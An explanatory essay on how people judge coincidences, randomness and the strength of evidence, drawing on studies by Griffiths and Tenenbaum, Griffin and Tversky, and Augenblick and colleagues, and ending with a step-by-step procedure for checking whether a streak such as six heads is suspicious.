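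Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted these responses with a model that assumes people choose one symbol at a time. For each choice, people consider how random the last two symbols would look, then the last three, and so on back to the start. One adjustable number controls how much this affects their choice. With the value Griffiths and Tenenbaum used, the chance of switching after a single head is 60%, as in the earlier research. It rises to about 75% after two heads, 87% after three and 95% after four.

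After Griffiths and Tenenbaum left out one sequence that fitted badly, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often listeners chose each sequence (1 is a perfect match). The omitted sequence was strict alternation, such as HTHTH, which listeners chose far less often than the model predicted. The model counts only heads and tails, so it cannot detect alternation as a pattern. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest adding alternation to the list of regular processes, which is reasonable but shows how much the measure depends on the alternatives people have in mind.

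The model's close fit to the listeners' answers doesn't mean that they understood chance. If they had chosen their answers by tossing coins, one response in 16 would have been five identical symbols, compared with about one in 1,400 under the model. Avoiding streaks is a mistake when imitating a fair coin, even if it comes from a sound sense of which sequences would be evidence that a coin is unfair.

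### Shared birthdays and exploding cans

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested judgements of coincidence directly by asking 93 Stanford undergraduates to imagine meeting groups of people and to rate, from 1 to 10, how big a coincidence their birthdays were. Some groups had two, four, six or eight unrelated birthdays. In others, some or all of the birthdays fell on the same day, in the same week or month, or on the same date in different months.

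Every list of four particular birthdays has the same probability, about 1 in 17.7 billion, just as every lottery combination is equally likely. Four people born on 3 August score differently on the log-ratio measure because a regular process, such as a party for people who share a birthday, would make four matching dates much more likely.

The measure ranked the groups almost as the students did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The main differences were that students thought four birthdays in the same month were a bigger coincidence than the measure implied, and that their ratings rose as the number of unrelated birthdays increased. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that a longer list gives people more chances to find a pattern or a date that matters to them.

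Another 120 students rated how random the same groups of birthdays were. These ratings had a correlation of −0.94 with the coincidence ratings, so birthdays that seemed more coincidental to the first students tended to seem less random to the second.

People also become more suspicious as more events coincide. Griffiths showed 64 people an animation of cans of an unstable explosive. They first learned that one exploding can could set off its neighbour after a short delay. Then two, three, four or six cans exploded at the same moment, which a chain reaction could not explain. Most people who saw two cans explode thought the explosions were independent, but most who saw six inferred a hidden common cause. They were right to be more suspicious of six, just as four printer jams suggest damp paper more strongly than two. Cao and Feigenson (2022) found that young children recognise coincidences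 as unexplained combinations of events, but only older children take account of how many events there are.

### When a coincidence becomes evidence

The log-ratio measure leaves out prior odds, so it can't explain why people dismiss some striking results as coincidences and accept others as evidence. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to someone's current belief, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability. As the likelihood ratio or the prior odds for the alternative increase, a mere coincidence becomes a suspicious one and then evidence.

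Griffiths tested this idea with 101 Stanford students. Some read about people who claimed to influence coin tosses with their minds. Scientists had tossed a fair coin 100 times in front of each person, and the numbers of heads were 47, 51, 55, 59, 63, 70, 87 and 99. The other students read about drugs that might affect the sex of unborn rats, with the same numbers given as the males in 100 births. About half the students in each group judged whether each result was just a coincidence or compelling evidence. The rest rated how likely it was that the person had psychic powers or that the drug worked.

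In both stories, students became more convinced as the numbers rose, but they accepted a drug effect at much lower numbers than psychic powers. They treated 63 males about the same as 87 heads, and 70 males about the same as 99 heads. One group rated how likely a power or drug effect was, and another chose whether to call each result a coincidence or evidence. The higher the first group's rating, the less often the second group called the result a coincidence, with a correlation of −0.98. Griffiths also estimated each student's prior probability. Among those who chose between coincidence and evidence, the median was 0.0004 for psychic powers and 0.23 for a drug effect.

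These results show that people take prior odds into account, but not that they weigh strong evidence correctly. If all possible chances are treated as equally likely under the alternative, 63 out of 100 gives a Bayes factor of only about 3.7, while 87 out of 100 gives nearly 2 trillion. Someone who started with a probability of 0.0004 that something was influencing the coin should therefore put the odds at about 700 million to 1 after seeing 87 heads. Yet the students as a group found 87 heads no more convincing than 63 males. Griffiths's model can match this because it fits a separate prior to each student, including very low ones for the most sceptical. But he notes that people's extreme judgements were more cautious than the model's.

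The students may have had a better reason to be cautious. Many people would find a cheat who switches coins more plausible than psychic powers. As with the two-headed coin and the skilled tosser, a student could be certain that something was wrong and still doubt one explanation of it. The students judged only the psychic explanation, so their answers don't show how strongly they suspected that something was wrong with the tosses.

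Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately, but draw irrational conclusions when they overestimate how plausible a new cause is. Johansen and Osman (2020), in *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, tested this account on real coincidences that people had recorded in diaries. The ratio was an important but partial predictor of how coincidental an event seemed. They define a coincidence as a surprising repetition that people attribute to chance because they have looked for a cause and found nothing more plausible. On this view, a feeling of coincidence usefully prompts people to investigate, and both believers and sceptics go wrong by settling on an explanation too soon.

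### Extreme proportions and small samples

People who can rank coincidences may still have trouble weighing evidence from different numbers of trials. Suppose a spun coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The strength of the evidence therefore depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails.

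| Result | Share of heads | Likelihood ratio for a bias towards heads over a bias towards tails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 100% | 3.4 |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 59% | 3.4 |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 58% | 7.6 |
| 55 heads in 100 spins | 55% | 58 |

Three heads in a row look the most impressive, but they are no better evidence than 10 heads in 17 spins, and much weaker evidence than 55 in 100.

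In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, first published in 1992), Griffin and Tversky distinguish between the "strength" of evidence, which is how extreme it is, and its "weight", which is how much of it there is. With coin spins, the strength is the proportion of heads and the weight is the number of spins. In a recommendation letter, the strength is how warm the letter is and the weight is how credible the writer is. They argue that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

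Experiments reported in *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) supported this. People overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when the proportion was extreme and the sample small, and underestimated it when the proportion was moderate and the sample large. The same bias can thus make people overconfident or underconfident, depending on the evidence.

Two earlier findings seemed to conflict. In experiments in the 1960s, Ward Edwards found that people changed their minds too little as evidence accumulated. In 1971, Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers were too confident that other studies would repeat their results. Tversky helps reconcile these findings by pointing out that Edwards gave people large samples of moderately strong evidence, while the researchers were judging fairly large effects in small samples.

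The pattern also appeared in predictions of behaviour. Tversky and Griffin asked people to predict what they and someone they had just met would do in a series of games where each player could cooperate or not. People were clearly overconfident about the stranger and slightly underconfident about themselves.

### Weak and strong signals

People can misjudge the strength of even a single piece of evidence. In the main experiment of Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, a computer picks one of two decks at random and shows participants one card from it. One deck has more diamonds than spades, and the other has the reverse proportions. Participants state the probability that the card came from each deck. If diamonds make up 60% of one deck and 40% of the other, a diamond gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the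 deck with more diamonds, and the correct probability for that deck is 60%.

Earlier experiments of this kind had almost always found that people changed their minds too little. But of 21 papers surveyed, none that showed people a single card or its equivalent had used evidence weaker than this 60% case. Augenblick and colleagues tested 16 strengths of evidence, with correct answers ranging from barely above 50% to about 95%. They used decks of 337 or 1,665 cards so that the proportions were hard to work out, and paid bonuses for accuracy. The 500 participants nearly always changed their minds in the right direction, and 96% of those who saw a card that carried no information correctly answered 50%.

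People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The switch came when the correct answer was about 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or less than one bit. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve in which, when the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is S, people react as if it were 0.88 × S<sup>0.76</sup>. The table shows what this curve implies.

| True likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Ratio people act on | Probability people give |
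|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 1.05 | 51.1% |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.16 | 53.7% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.56 | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.6 | 72% |
| 10 | 91% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 20 | 95% | 7.6 | 88% |

People treat the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they are, though the errors for weak evidence look small in percentage points. For the strongest cards, they respond to about two-thirds of the evidence, measured in bits.

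Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the strength of evidence. People can see which deck a diamond favours but have only a rough idea of how much it favours it, so they shift their estimate towards a moderate strength. That estimate is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. As this explanation predicts, the errors were larger among people whose answers were more erratic and smaller after people had practised. The pattern was the same in a follow-up experiment with another 500 people, in which the prior probability of one deck was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. People gave the prior about 98% of its proper weight overall, though they neglected it more when the evidence was strong.

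This can be consistent with the birthday results. Someone who treats a ratio of 10 as if it were 5 and a ratio of 20 as if it were 8 still ranks the two correctly. To match the students' ratings closely, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had to raise their measure to the power 0.48, which shrinks large differences more than small ones. That might reflect the same insensitivity to strength, although people would have to compress very large differences on any scale from 1 to 10.

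### Basketball, betting and share prices

Card decks are artificial, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of an imaginary game as it unfolded. An early basket is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end can be decisive. Compared with a statistical forecast, the fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching from one to the other in the third.

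With real betting and share prices, nobody knows how much each piece of news should change the forecast. Augenblick and colleagues therefore compared how much forecasts moved with how much their uncertainty fell. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the uncertainty can be measured by p × (1 − p). The movement from each change in the forecast is the square of that change. For a forecaster who uses evidence correctly, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average. A forecast that rises from 50% to 60% and then returns to 50% has a movement of 0.02 but leaves the uncertainty unchanged. If this happens too often, the forecaster is overreacting.

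They applied this test to more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events, and to about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Option prices reflect what traders think the index might be worth on a future date. In both markets, forecasts moved too much when the outcome was far away and news was usually weak. Closer to the outcome, they moved too little. For options, the excess movement disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks.

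The markets are weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments, because prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, and the time left is only a rough guide to how informative the news is. But the markets suggest that the pattern is not limited to people doing unfamiliar sums for small bonuses.

### Applying the findings to streaks and rare events

None of these experiments tested how people compare a single rare event with a streak. The closest is an additional treatment in which Augenblick and colleagues showed people several cards. People reacted less to them than to a single card with the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky had found. This suggests that if a streak and a single event are equally strong evidence, people will tend to underrate the streak. But even the strongest single card in the main experiment had about a 1 in 21 chance of coming from the less likely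 deck, which is far from 1 in 10,000, so applying these results to the failed part and the 14 heads is an inference.

A short streak is likely to make people too suspicious of a slight bias. Three heads in three tosses is the most extreme proportion possible, but it is only 1.7 times as probable with a coin that has a 60% chance of heads as with a fair coin. For five heads in five tosses, the ratio is 2.5. These ratios are low because there have been so few tosses, which people tend to overlook.

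Some errors make people underestimate the evidence from a long streak, while others make them overestimate it. Five heads and 14 heads are both 100% heads, so someone who goes mainly by the proportion will not see how much the extra nine add. Those nine heads multiply the likelihood ratio for a two-headed coin over a fair one by 512. The tendency to discount strong evidence would add to this underreaction. If the fitted curve from the card experiment held for much stronger evidence, people would treat the ratio of 16,384 for 14 heads as about 140. However, people who underestimate how often a fair coin produces long runs will exaggerate the evidence. Combined with the other errors, this could leave their suspicion too weak, too strong or about right.

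The part's single failure is even harder to judge, because the ratio is only 2 if the failure rate is doubled but 5,000 if a fault makes the part fail half the time. Someone who can't decide between these and settles on 20 will overstate the evidence for a doubled rate by a factor of 10 and understate the evidence for the fault by a factor of 250. People may also treat the 1 in 10,000 probability itself as a measure of the evidence, which repeats the argument from improbability.

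These findings don't show which result people would find more suspicious. Representativeness might make the streak stand out because it forms a visible pattern, unlike a single failure. But people also tend to discount repeated evidence, which would make the failure seem more suspicious. An experiment could separate these effects by giving people both results, with the same stated probabilities and the same explicit alternatives, and asking for odds.

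### A checking procedure

Each documented error has a fairly simple remedy. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in a row and someone suspects it has two heads.

1. **State the alternative and calculate how probable it makes the result.** This replaces the question of whether the streak looks random. A two-headed coin makes six heads certain.
2. **Use the same chance for every toss of a fair coin, whatever came before.** Six heads then have a probability of 1/64. Someone who expects a fair coin to switch 60% of the time would get about 1 in 195 and doubt the coin too much.
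3. **Include every trial instead of judging by the proportion.** If the alternative is a 60% bias towards one side or the other, 36 heads in 66 tosses are as informative about its direction as six heads in six.
4. **Use the calculated ratio even if it feels wrong.** Intuition tends to make ratios close to 1 seem too large and high ratios too small. Here the ratio is 64, or six bits.
5. **Write down the prior odds separately, preferably before seeing the result.** If one coin in 10,000 has two heads, the streak leaves odds of about 156 to 1 against it. This guards against accepting an implausible cause because the coincidence is striking.
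6. **Check how many other opportunities there were and who chose what to report.** Six heads mean less if someone picked them out of a long series of tosses.
7. **Choose the next test by how much it could change the odds.** In another treatment, which Augenblick and colleagues describe in a 2023 version of their paper, people could buy extra evidence and bought too much of the weak kind and too little of the strong kind. Another head would only double the odds of a two-headed coin, but turning the coin over would settle the matter.
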